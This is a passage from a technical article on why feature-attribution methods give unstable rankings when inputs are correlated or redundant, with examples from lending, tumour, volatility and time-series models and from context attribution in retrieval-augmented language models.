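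When the condition is met, retraining can change the reason a lender gives for refusing an applicant. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five sources of income, such as salary and bonus, correlated at 0.7. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues recommend training several models with different seeds and averaging each feature's attributions. This changes only the explanation, and the lender can keep using one model for its decisions. If the models are independent, averaging over M of them divides the standard deviation σ by √M. To keep the probability of a wrong order below 5%, the analyst needs approximately

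M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

One paper reports that averaging 25 models reduced flips within correlated groups to below 1% on synthetic data. The result was less favourable in a separate comparison in the same paper, where flips fell from 16–19% for single models to 3–4% for averages of 25.

Averaging worked much less well for the perimeter and area of the largest nuclei in the tumour data:

| Models in the average | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
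|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 45% | 44% | 45% | 30% | 0% |

The zero at 50 means little because Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50 models, so they had one average of all 50 and nothing to compare it with. For this pair, Δ/σ is about 0.15, which by the formula requires about 120 models. By the same calculation, a new average of 50 models would still give the wrong order about 14% of the time.

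For two equally important features, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough to rank them reliably. Their average attributions move closer together as models are added, but which one is slightly higher still depends on chance. Caraker and colleagues therefore report such features as tied if their averages differ by less than 1.96 standard errors. This rule gives up completeness, as their theorem requires.

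If the features in each group of the synthetic data were equally important, as the theory assumes, averaging should not have produced a stable order. Perhaps the models shared a training sample in which one feature happened to look slightly stronger. Averaging would then consistently rank that feature higher, and a new sample could reverse the order.

### Sequential trees and the limits of averaging

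The companion paper suggests why boosted trees are unstable. If the first tree happens to use loan instead of its near-copy, repayment, it removes part of the signal they share. The remaining errors then slightly favour loan in later trees, so an arbitrary early choice can grow into a large difference in attribution. Caraker and colleagues call this first-mover bias.

One experiment used synthetic data with 50 features in ten groups of five. Adding trees to a single model concentrated attribution more on one feature in the group. The concentration did not grow when the same number of trees was spread over independently trained models and the attributions were averaged.

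They also measured stability as the average rank correlation between feature rankings from 50 repeated runs. Their method, DASH, trains 200 varied models, selects up to 30 that are accurate and rely on different features, and averages their SHAP values.

| Method | Stability, correlation 0 | Stability, correlation 0.9 | Prediction error, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.613 |
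| One very large model | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.733 |
| Average over 30 new seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.576 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.591 |

Retraining with new seeds worked as well as DASH, so the benefit seems to come from averaging independent models. The very large model is weaker evidence for first-mover bias because it also predicted worst and was the least stable method even when the features were uncorrelated. The differences look small partly because the measure covers all 50 features, and much of a ranking depends on the order of the groups, which changes less.

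In another experiment, Caraker and colleagues separated the effect of the training data from that of the seed by combining seven data sets with seven model seeds, for 49 runs at a correlation of 0.9. For the best single model, the data accounted for 38% of the variation in attributions and the seed for 41%. DASH reduced the variation due to the seed by 86%, but the variation due to the data by only 31%.

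Averaging models trained on one data set therefore mostly removes the randomness of training. It leaves most of the sampling error that the regression formulas describe, which only new data can reduce. DASH raised stability on the tumour data from 0.38 to 0.93, but every run used the same training cases, so the increase is not evidence that a new group of patients would produce the same ranking.

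### A small test with DistilBERT

Caraker and colleagues also trained a small language model, DistilBERT, five times with different seeds to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They ranked words by how much attention each received from other positions, then compared neighbouring words. The order was unstable for 14.5% of neighbouring pairs, and training for three times as long did not change this figure.

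With only five models, a single exception can make the flip rate look high. The flip rate for "not" and "bad" was 40%. One model that differs from the other four is enough to produce that rate, because four of the ten possible pairs then disagree.

In a second test, Caraker and colleagues added random noise to the model's weights instead of retraining it, and 88% of pairs became unstable. They describe these noisy versions as representing the full Rashomon set, but models in that set must be nearly equally accurate, and random noise does not guarantee this. The retrained models are therefore the better guide. Even those results concern attention rather than SHAP values, and the test did not measure whether neighbouring words were correlated. Caraker and colleagues call the results preliminary.

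### When linear regression also misses the true ranking

In June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino, two Bank of England staff members writing in a personal capacity, published a larger simulation in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank's blog. They generated data sets with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the target was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one version and correlated in the other, where the median absolute correlation was about 0.20 and a few correlations were much stronger.

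The study fitted linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. It explained each model with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one feature. It compared the rankings of the top ten features with the order of the true coefficients, and repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

The rankings were close to perfect when features were independent, but with correlated features the median rank agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. Features among the true top three often dropped far down the list, and features with little or no effect rose into the top three. Cickovic and Serafino conclude that popular explanation methods become unreliable when features are even mildly correlated.

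Correlation between features does not distort marginal SHAP or permutation importance for a fitted linear model. If the ranking is wrong, either the fitted coefficients are wrong or the comparison is between different quantities. Even a perfect description of the fitted model would have failed in the same way, so the explanation method is not the cause.

Coefficients this far off are surprising with 50,000 rows. If every pair of the 50 features had a correlation of exactly 0.20, the VIF would be only 1.23, which raises standard errors by 11%. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and two standardised features have coefficients 0.1 apart with independent estimation errors. The VIF would have to reach about 250 before their estimated coefficients swapped order in 16% of samples.

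Sampling error at the typical correlation of 0.20 therefore cannot explain the result alone. The median correlation can be low even when a few features are almost exact combinations of others, and these could have very high VIFs. Heavy noise or nearly equal coefficients would also make swaps more likely. The correlated features may also have had unequal variances. SHAP values depend on how much each feature varies as well as on its coefficient, so they would then rank the features differently from the raw coefficients even if the regression were perfect. The post reports neither VIFs nor the noise level, so we cannot tell from it which explanation is right.

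For forests and neural networks, the errors could come from the fit, the explanation or both. The simulation compares each explanation only with the formula that generated the data, not with the fitted model. It therefore shows that a ranking can be a poor guide to the true formula, but it doesn't show that SHAP or LIME misdescribed the models.

### Comparison with the regression predictions

**Sample size.** If attributions behave like regression coefficients, larger samples should make them more stable. The most direct evidence for this comes from the sea-temperature networks. Caraker and colleagues also found signs of this effect in boosted trees when they reduced the information in a sample without removing rows. When the two classes were equally common, 7 of 20 correlated pairs were unstable, compared with all 20 when one class was five times as common as the other. In a similar test,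 deleting 10% of the values at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 to 20. The Bank staff's simulation used only one sample size, so although it appears to be an exception, it cannot show whether more data would have helped.

The prediction that stronger correlation brings more instability holds when the difference in importance between two features stays the same. It can fail across the pairs in a real data set, where that difference varies. In the tumour data, the most unstable pairs were not simply the most correlated ones, but those that were both highly correlated and similar in importance. In the sea-temperature results, stronger correlation also made the task easier, so average accuracy rose while poor explanations became more common.

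Krell and colleagues' blocks confirm that the total attribution for a group of correlated features can be much more reliable than the individual features' shares of it. Cickovic and Serafino also recommend reporting groups, and Caraker and colleagues suggest giving a total for each correlated group with a warning about the order of the features within it.

As in regression, a group's total is correct only if the analyst keeps the signs. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues average absolute SHAP values, which can exaggerate the total. In their companion paper, they first average signed values across models.

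## Time-series networks and correlated time steps

A forecasting network often receives the most recent values of a series as separate inputs, called lags. Of the inputs that neural networks commonly use, lags most closely resemble the collinear features of a regression. Two neighbouring lags are measurements of the same quantity in the same unit, so simplicity bias barely favours one over the other. Their correlation comes from the process that generates the series and usually persists in the test data, so test error is little help in determining how a network divides its weight between them.

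Some architectures treat lags differently. In a recurrent network, the oldest value passes through many updates of the hidden state before the forecast, while the newest passes through only one. A fully connected network starts training with no built-in difference between lags.

### Today, yesterday or their average

Suppose a kiosk forecasts tomorrow's ice-cream sales from daily temperatures, standardised to mean 0 and variance 1. Temperatures on neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.95, and each further day apart multiplies the correlation by 0.95. Sales equal tomorrow's temperature plus unrelated influences with a variance of 4. The table gives the mean squared error of four formulas, first for forecasting tomorrow's temperature and then for sales.

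| Formula | Error for temperature | Error for sales |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 × today | 0.10 | 4.10 |
| 0.90 × yesterday | 0.19 | 4.19 |
| 0.475 × today + 0.475 × yesterday | 0.12 | 4.12 |
| 1.90 × today − 0.95 × yesterday | 0.19 | 4.19 |

Using yesterday's value instead of today's nearly doubles the error for temperature but raises it by only 2% for sales, because most of the error in sales comes from influences that no temperature reading could predict. The variance inflation factor is 10.3 in both cases, but the noise in sales makes the formulas much harder to tell apart. With one year of records, least squares would rank yesterday's value above today's in about 8% of samples for sales and almost never for temperature.

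Formulas with similar errors can still give different forecasts. The sales forecasts from the first two formulas typically differ by 0.30, which is 15% of the typical forecast error, although their typical errors differ by only 1%. Forecasts based on the two-day average also respond less to new information, changing about 30% less from one day to the next than forecasts based on today alone.

A longer window makes each lag harder to separate from the others, but only up to a point. In this series, the first and last days of a window have a VIF of 10.3 and every day in between has a VIF of 19.5, whether the window covers ten days or a hundred. The VIFs stay the same because a day's two neighbours already contain all the information that the rest of the window has about it.

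### Volatility forecasts with nearly equal errors

Stock volatility, which measures how much a price fluctuates, gives a real case of persistent inputs and a noisy target. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, trained networks to forecast the next day's volatility of S&P 500 stocks from the previous 100 daily values. They used about 2.3 million cases for fitting and 564,795 later ones for testing. They combined four architectures with three optimizers and trained each combination 13 times:

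- The architectures were a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a transformer and an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network.
- The optimizers were plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam and Muon, a newer method that adjusts whole matrices of weights together.

The average squared errors of the 12 combinations ranged from 57% to 59% of the target's variance. Only seven of the 66 pairwise comparisons between combinations showed a statistically significant difference. Ordinary least squares on the same 100 lags did about as well as the best networks.

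The networks nevertheless relied on different days. Cortesi and colleagues averaged absolute SHAP values for each lag and found that LSTMs trained with Adam relied mainly on recent days, while those trained with Muon also gave considerable weight to a band of days in the middle of the window. In convolutional networks, recent days dominated under every optimizer, and the differences were in the weaker lags. Grouping two or three adjacent days would not remove the disagreement between the LSTMs, because the middle of a 100-day window is too far from the most recent days.

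Another experiment compared optimizers using the same starting weights and the same order of training cases. In 11 of 12 comparisons, switching the optimizer changed the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as changing the starting weights did. Retraining with new seeds, the usual check for instability, would therefore miss much of the variation among equally accurate models. Sampling error cannot explain the differences, because every network learned from the same data.

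The optimizer's update rule may not be the only cause. Cortesi and colleagues tuned each combination separately, which gave the fully connected networks a weight-decay setting of 0.01 for Adam and 0.91 for Muon. Weight decay acts much like a ridge penalty, so it can change how correlated lags share weight. Training length also differed in some comparisons.

In the matched runs, predictions differed by 5–17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7%. This contrast is expected when the target is noisy, and the ice-cream example shows a similar one with two simple formulas.

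These differences can matter in practice. In the test period, a portfolio of the stocks with the highest predicted volatility replaced 16.5% of its holdings each day when the forecasts came from a fully connected network trained with SGD, and 10.7% when the network was trained with Muon. The ratio of return to risk, before trading costs, was 0.85 in both cases. A network that averages over more days would change its forecasts more slowly, so the portfolio would trade less, but the study did not test whether this explains the gap.

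A linear model called HAR (heterogeneous autoregressive) had the lowest error, 56.7% of the variance. It groups the collinear features before fitting, replacing the separate lags with average volatility over the last 5, 22 and 66 days.

### Explaining windows instead of single steps

Analysts can also group lags when they explain a trained network. João Bento and colleagues introduced TimeSHAP in 2021 for recurrent networks. It calculates SHAP values for whole features, time steps or single cells (one feature at one time step). To save computation, it treats old steps that contribute little as one group. WindowSHAP, which Amin Nayebi and colleagues published in 2023, divides the series into windows and treats each window as one player in the Shapley calculation. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* that TimeSHAP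 replaces missing values with the mean, while WindowSHAP either samples or replaces missing windows. Neither approach accounts for the correlation between a missing stretch and the known values around it.

The ice-cream formulas show what a window's total preserves. Suppose that today and yesterday were both 2 units warmer than average.

| Formula | Credit to today | Credit to yesterday | Credit to the two-day window |
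|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 × today | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 0.90 × yesterday | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.475 × today + 0.475 × yesterday | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| 1.90 × today − 0.95 × yesterday | 3.8 | −1.9 | 1.9 |

The total is almost the same for all four formulas, just as the summed contribution of correlated regressors is stable. But it does not show which day a formula uses, or that the last formula extrapolates a trend. If yesterday had been only 1 unit above average, the last formula would forecast 2.85 and the second 0.9.

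Grouping also makes the calculation feasible, because ten windows have only 1,024 subsets, while a hundred separate lags have 2¹⁰⁰. But in a series like the temperatures, averages over adjacent ten-day windows still have a correlation of 0.72, so neighbouring windows can split credit too, especially for days close to the boundary.

*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of detail using an LSTM and synthetic data. Each input had eight features over 24 time steps. The target depended on one feature at steps 8 to 10 and another at steps 16 to 18, so the two signals were centred on steps 9 and 17.

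- SHAP on whole features identified the two features but not when they mattered.
- WindowSHAP assigned credit to stretches of time but not to features.
- GroupSegment-SHAP, which groups features as well as time steps, placed the centres at 13.0 and 11.5, in the wrong order.
- TempShap, which treats every cell as a separate player, placed them at 9.4 and 16.4.

This test favours attribution to single time steps, because Zhao and colleagues generated the inputs independently at each step, so neighbouring steps carried no information about the one that mattered. The result therefore shows that single-step attribution can work when the steps are uncorrelated, a case in which regression would also have no problem with multicollinearity. On real weather, electricity and exchange-rate data, most of TempShap's profiles over time were nearly flat. The networks may have used the whole window evenly,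 or they may have spread one shared effect over many correlated steps.

Even when inputs are grouped, an explainer still needs a way to fill in missing groups. Hertel and colleagues built SHAPformer, a transformer that learns to forecast with some groups of inputs hidden, so SHAP values can be calculated without inventing values for the missing inputs. They compared it with an ordinary transformer explained by two methods. One sampled each missing input independently, and the other sampled past electricity load in seven daily groups.

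On synthetic load data, SHAPformer's importance scores were close to the reference scores, computed by applying SHAP to the formula that generated the data, except mainly that SHAPformer underrated the month. Both sampling explainers were further off for past load, hour of the day and day of the week, so grouping by day was not enough. On real load data from Germany, SHAPformer ranked past load first, while both sampling explainers assigned it much less importance and favoured the hour and the weekday. Past load overlaps with these two features because last week's load contains daily and weekly patterns, and the method of filling in affects how the shared importance is divided among them.

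The comparison involves two different networks as well as different explainers. The networks' forecast errors were within about 1% of each other, but equally accurate networks can rely on different inputs. On the real data, SHAPformer took 0.6 seconds per explanation, compared with 484 seconds for independent sampling and 3.5 seconds for daily groups.

### Adding redundant inputs on purpose

Researchers can test the effect of redundancy more directly by creating it. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, generated a feature x₂ that gradually becomes a copy of x₁:

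x₂ = αx₁ + √(1 − α²) × noise

As α rose towards 1 in this synthetic test, the attributions from SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT became increasingly unstable. DeepLIFT traces differences from a baseline back through a network's layers.

A simpler test duplicated one sensor channel in data resembling smartphone recordings of physical activity. Integrated gradients gave the original channel a score of 0.42 and the copy 0.40, DeepLIFT gave 0.38 and 0.36, and SHAP gave 0.33 and 0.31. One would expect this nearly even split for exact copies after training from small starting weights.

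For real data, Sengupta and colleagues merged a redundant pair of features into one and measured how much the explanation changed. The networks for these data sets were fully connected, with two layers. Zero means no change:

| Method | Brain recordings (EEG) | Activity recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.996 |
| SHAP | 0.914 | 0.765 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.972 | 0.997 |
| Permutation importance | 0.967 | 0.998 |
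| MCIR, the researchers' own method | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are weak evidence that the methods fail. Suppose two copies both have the value 1 and the model adds them, so integrated gradients credits each with 1. The test merges them by removing one copy and doubling the other, which then has a credit of 2. It compares this 2 with the remaining copy's original credit of 1. The total credit is 2 before and after, but the test records a change because it leaves out the removed copy's credit.

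The zeros for MCIR follow from how the study defines its score, according to a note on the results. One entry for a different test is −0.29, although the score is supposed to be a distance, which cannot be negative. Sengupta and colleagues also point out that an explanation that never changes gets a perfect reliability score even though it provides no information about the model.

Zhao and colleagues used redundancy to compare Shapley values with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the error grows when an analyst replaces one cell with its average. Two features were equally noisy copies of the signal that determined the target. The researchers removed both to measure their joint value, then calculated what share of it each method credited to the pair:

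| Correlation between the copies | TempShap | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 104% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 109% | 42% |
| 0.20 | 72% | 84% |

The results in the last row vary too much to show a difference. The first row follows from arithmetic if the network gives the copies equal weight. Suppose the signal has variance 1 and the model is ½x₁ + ½x₂. Removing both copies raises the squared error by 1, but removing either one alone raises it by only ¼, so the leave-one-out scores add up to ½. In the Shapley calculation, the first copy to enter reduces the error by ¾ and the second by ¼. Each copy therefore receives an average of ½, and the two scores add up to the full 1.

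Zhao and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the remaining copy, which compensates for the missing one. For a fixed model, the shortfall depends more on how the model splits its weight between the copies. If the model put all its weight on one copy, leave-one-out would assign the full value to the pair, however redundant the data were.

Treating each feature's whole history as one player gave the same pair about 3.5 times its joint value, and the split between the copies changed from seed to seed. Grouping over time did not help because the correlation was between two features at the same time step, which stayed in separate groups. Removing one copy's entire history while keeping the other's also created inputs very unlike the training data.

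TempShap's advantage in a further test depended on how the researchers removed inputs. They deleted cells in the order each method ranked them and measured how quickly the forecasts got worse. When they replaced deleted cells with averages, TempShap's ranking beat leave-one-out in 26 of 27 runs and PAX-TS, a method that disturbs small parts of the series, in 24. When they replaced deleted cells with values predicted from the remaining cells, it beat leave-one-out in only 11 runs and PAX-TS in only 3. When time steps are correlated, a deletion test can therefore favor an explanation because both make the same assumption about missing inputs.

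### Earlier values that act through later ones

When time steps are correlated, an analyst has to decide whether to credit indirect effects. For example, yesterday's value may influence today's, while the model uses only today's. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that yesterday's value should get no credit in this case, because an input should receive credit only if it still affects the output once all the other inputs are known.

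The paper tests this with an earlier value x₁, a later value x₂ and three linear models. In the first two cases, x₂ equals δx₁ plus random noise. In the third, x₂ equals δx₁ exactly:

- Model A computes βx₂ and ignores x₁.
- Model B computes βx₂ + γx₁ and uses both.
- Model C computes βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁). The part in brackets is zero for all real data, so the model always gives the same result as βx₂.

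By the paper's criterion, x₁ should receive credit only in model B. The experiment gave these average scores for x₁:

| Method | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE (a version of LIME for time series) | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
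| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| FIT and WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Most methods, including Kernel SHAP and TimeSHAP, passed the test on model A. This result contradicts the paper's own proof sketch, in which both marginal and conditional SHAP assign credit to x₁ in that model. It is consistent with the formulas for linear models, in which only conditional SHAP assigns credit to an unused input. Autocorrelation alone therefore does not cause marginal SHAP or gradients to present indirect effects as direct ones.

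In model C, gradients and marginal SHAP give x₁ some credit because they also depend on how the formula behaves for inputs unlike the data. Whether that is an error depends on the purpose of the explanation.

The criterion also has a problem when x₂ is an exact multiple of x₁. Either value alone then determines the output, so neither has any further effect once the other is known. Applied consistently, the criterion would assign zero credit to both, even though the model's output depends on the information they share.

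FIT and WinIT replace a missing input with a value that is likely given the others, and Dynamask uses a smoothed version of the series. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* considers these three the most promising starting point because they gave no credit in models A and C. But FIT and WinIT missed the direct effect in model B, and Dynamask barely detected it.

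Correlation does not explain these misses well. The saliency scores imply that δ is 0.5, which gives a correlation of about 0.45 if x₁ has variance 1. Knowing x₂ then leaves about 80% of the variance of x₁ unexplained, and model B responds to this remaining variation. Replacing x₁ with a likely value should have changed the output noticeably, so some other part of these methods or their implementation must be responsible.

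### Failures with other causes

Poor explanations of time-series networks can have causes other than correlated inputs. In an influential early study from 2020, Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues tested saliency methods on recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers, using synthetic series in which they knew which features mattered and when. The methods often failed to identify which features mattered at which time steps. The researchers attributed this mainly to the conflation of the time and feature dimensions, since a saliency map might highlight an important time step but spread the credit over irrelevant features at that step. They improved the maps by scoring the time steps first and then the features within each step.

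In later synthetic tests, TempShap recovered both the features and the times, and PAX-TS did so less precisely. Methods that remove or disturb single cells can therefore avoid the confusion. Those tests did not include gradient saliency, so they do not overturn the 2020 result for the methods it examined.

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared attribution methods on hospital records, using three prediction tasks and three networks. They removed the inputs that each method ranked as important or unimportant and measured the change in the prediction. Integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP beat a random ranking in all nine combinations of task and network, while LIME and DeepLIFT each did worse than it in three. On the networks with attention, a method that weights attention by gradients did best overall.

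This benchmark shows that some methods provide information about clinical networks, but it does not test whether they separate time from features, because nobody knows the correct cells in hospital records. DeepLIFT's three losses all involved networks with attention. Fan and colleagues suggest that its layer-by-layer calculation does not handle well how attention compensates when part of its input changes. If so, the method would have this fault even if all the inputs were independent.

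Software problems can also make attributions wrong. Cortesi and colleagues first explained their transformers with DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks. The attributions did not add up to the predictions, and the program displayed a warning that one of the layers was unsupported. They switched to Kernel SHAP for all the transformers. Checking the sum can catch a faulty calculation, but it cannot detect an arbitrary split between correlated lags, because such a split still adds up correctly.

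Explanations can also be poor when a network has no lagged inputs. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a simple three-variable model of chaotic motion, from the values of the three variables at a single moment. The network explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data. Because the researchers knew the governing equations, they could calculate the sensitivities and attributions of the physical system itself. The network's explanations could differ most from these reference values in the regions where its forecasts were most accurate.

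## Language models and repeated information

Repeated text in a prompt can produce attribution scores that resemble those for collinear inputs. If a document states a fact twice, an attribution method may split the credit between the two statements or give none to either. But the cause is different from multicollinearity. This problem arises within a single fixed model, even when an analyst can delete each statement separately, whereas the DistilBERT test concerned differences between retrained models.

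The problem matters most in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where software searches for relevant passages and adds them to a language model's prompt as context. Context attribution scores each passage or sentence by how much it contributed to the model's answer.

### When either passage is enough

Suppose that a model answers correctly if its prompt contains passage A, passage B or both, and wrongly if it contains neither. Let a be 1 if A is present and 0 if it is missing, and define b in the same way for B. Counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the model's output is

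a + b − ab

Two inputs are functionally redundant if either one alone is enough for the model to produce the output. Functional redundancy is a property of the model, not of the data, so two passages can be redundant without sharing any words, provided the model can get the answer from either one. Identical passages are not redundant if the model can use only the first.

Leave-one-out here deletes one passage at a time. It gives both passages a score of 0 because the remaining passage still supports the answer. In the Shapley calculation, the first passage added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each passage averages ½ over the two possible orders.

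A linear surrogate is a regression of the model's output on a and b, fitted to altered copies of the prompt, as in LIME. If each copy includes each passage with probability p, independently of the other, the coefficient on a is the average output with A minus the average output without it. The average is 1 with A and p without it, because the output is then 1 only if B is present. The same reasoning applies to B, so each passage scores 1 − p.

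Gradients require continuous inputs, so suppose that a and b can take any value from 0 to 1 and that the network outputs a + b, capped at 1. When both passages are present, the sum is 2, so a small change to either leaves the output at 1. The gradient is therefore zero for both passages, an effect known as saturation. Integrated gradients starting from an empty prompt gives each passage ½, because the gradient for each is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second.

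The next table compares this model with two others:

| Method | Either passage is enough | Both passages are needed | The model uses only A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | 1 and 0 |
| Linear surrogate | 1 − p and 1 − p | p and p | 1 and 0 |

Neither the Shapley value nor a surrogate with p = ½ distinguishes the case where either passage is enough on its own from the case where both are needed. Leave-one-out does, but it gives redundant passages the same score as passages the model does not use.

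An analyst can test each input alone to find out whether either was enough or the answer depended on both. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) uses such a rule for vision-language models with two inputs. If the model gives the same answer with each input alone as it does with both, either one was enough. If neither input alone produces that answer, it depended on both. A model that can produce the answer without any input would also give it in both tests, so the analyst needs a further run with neither input.

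### Why more deletions do not help

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use a linear surrogate to explain a language model's response. Their method, also called ContextCite, has four steps:

1. Delete sentences from the context at random, keeping each one with probability ½.
2. Record the probability that the model would give the original response with the remaining context, and convert it to log-odds.
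3. Repeat this between 32 and 256 times.
4. Fit a lasso regression with one regressor per sentence, equal to 1 if the sentence was present and 0 if not. The coefficients are the attribution scores.

These regressors are uncorrelated by design, however similar the sentences are, because the random deletions don't depend on the text. A small set of deletions still contains chance correlations. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, the context had 98 sentences and they used only 32 deletions, so the columns were exactly collinear. This part of the problem is ordinary multicollinearity, and it disappears as the analyst adds deletions.

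The split between redundant passages remains. For the either-passage model with p = ½, the fitted surrogate approaches

0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b

The formula predicts 1.25 when both passages are present, 0.75 when one is and 0.25 when neither is. The true outputs are 1, 1 and 0. The prediction is always off by 0.25 because the formula has no term for the product ab. With n deletions, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, which is 0.06 for 64 deletions and 0.005 for 10,000. More deletions give a more precise estimate of 0.5, but they do not show that either passage alone was enough.

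Also, unlike with collinear regressors, the difference between the two coefficients in this surrogate is no less certain than their sum.

With more than two copies, the surrogate can lose most of the credit. A copy affects the output only when all the others are missing, which becomes rare as their number grows. With p = ½, the scores are:

| Copies of the fact | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley value, each | Surrogate, each | Surrogate, all copies together |
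|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The lasso makes this worse. Because these regressors are uncorrelated, the lasso shrinks equal coefficients by the same amount instead of keeping one copy of a repeated fact. If a fact appears five times, the penalty may remove all five copies.

Standard tests of context attribution may not detect the problem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete random sets of sentences, add up the scores of those that remain, and calculate the rank correlation between these totals and the actual probabilities of the response. ContextCite did well on this test with two language models and three benchmarks. But the surrogates for the either-passage model and for a model that needs both passages would each score 0.82.

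Measuring effects in log-odds can remove one kind of saturation. Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer are −5 with no passage and each passage adds 10. The probability is 0.7% with neither passage, 99.3% with one and 99.99997% with both. Leave-one-out scores based on log-probability are only 0.007 each, although deleting both passages lowers the log-probability by 5. The gradient of the probability is also close to zero. On the log-odds scale, the surrogate correctly gives each passage 10. Using log-odds does not help if a second statement of the fact leaves them unchanged, because the passages are then redundant on that scale too.

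### RISE and near-duplicate passages

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a method meant to handle redundancy, called RISE (Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation). It credits each part of a prompt with the information that it provides about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt provides. If Cᵢ is one part, T is the output and C₋ᵢ is everything else in the prompt, the score before scaling is the conditional mutual information

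I(Cᵢ; T | C₋ᵢ)

RISE divides each score by the total, so that the scores add up to 1.

Sengupta and colleagues prove that RISE gives exact duplicates a score of zero each, because the information in one is available from the other. RISE therefore gives the same result as leave-one-out in the either-passage example. If the prompt contains nothing else useful, the total is also zero, so the scores can't be divided by it.

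This does not match the paper's motivating example, in which two people give the same directions to a café. Sengupta and colleagues want the first person to receive the credit and the second almost none, but the definition treats the two alike. The definition also contradicts their proposition that adding a redundant passage leaves the other scores unchanged. If a single passage contains the answer, its score is positive, but adding a copy reduces that score to zero.

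In the experiments, they duplicated instructions, paraphrased and reordered prompts, and added overlapping passages to questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension data set. They compared explanations only when the model's output stayed the same. One test used 20 examples, and another used 30 examples with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019:

| Measure | Attention | Deletion | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
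| Rank agreement between prompt versions (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Splitting across duplicates (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2: splitting across overlapping passages (lower is better) | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GPT-2: extra fall in answer likelihood from removing the top two parts instead of the bottom two (higher is better) | −3.15 | 3.79 | 3.79 |

RISE did no better than leave-one-out in the GPT-2 test, where even the standard deviations were identical. This is unsurprising because both methods measure what a part adds when everything else is present. A low splitting score is also weak evidence of success here, because a method can get one by giving the overlapping passages almost no credit.

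In the first test, RISE split credit across duplicates more than attention did, although Sengupta and colleagues describe RISE as better at suppressing redundancy. In a separate breakdown in the same paper, RISE has much lower splitting scores, between 0.06 and 0.10, and rank agreement of about 0.7. Sengupta and colleagues do not reconcile the two sets of results, so the results are weak evidence for RISE.

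### Masking one copy or every copy

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that models behave like the either-passage example. The paper studies long documents with text, tables and charts, in which a sentence often restates a number from a chart. Benchmarks for such documents usually mark one location as the source of the answer.

To find out how common other copies are, Yuan and colleagues used the language model Claude to search the documents for every place that established the required fact on its own. Two people then checked a sample. In one benchmark, Claude found a copy outside the marked location for 19.5% of the questions, and correcting for the copies it missed raises the estimate to 30–33%. Copies were most common in financial reports, where they affected about half of the questions.

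For the masking experiment, the researchers selected 59 facts with copies and 98 control facts whose key words or numbers appeared only in the marked location. For nearly all of these facts, the model received six pages, including the marked location and any copy. They covered the marked location with a grey box, or replaced its text for a text-only model, and asked the question again. They then covered every known copy too.

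The next table includes only questions that the model answered correctly without masking. The last column before the controls gives the share of answers that stayed correct when the marked location was masked but became wrong when every copy was masked.

| Model | Questions with copies | Still correct, marked location masked | Still correct, all copies masked | Correct, then wrong | Controls still correct, marked location masked |
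|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 55% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 46% | 20% |
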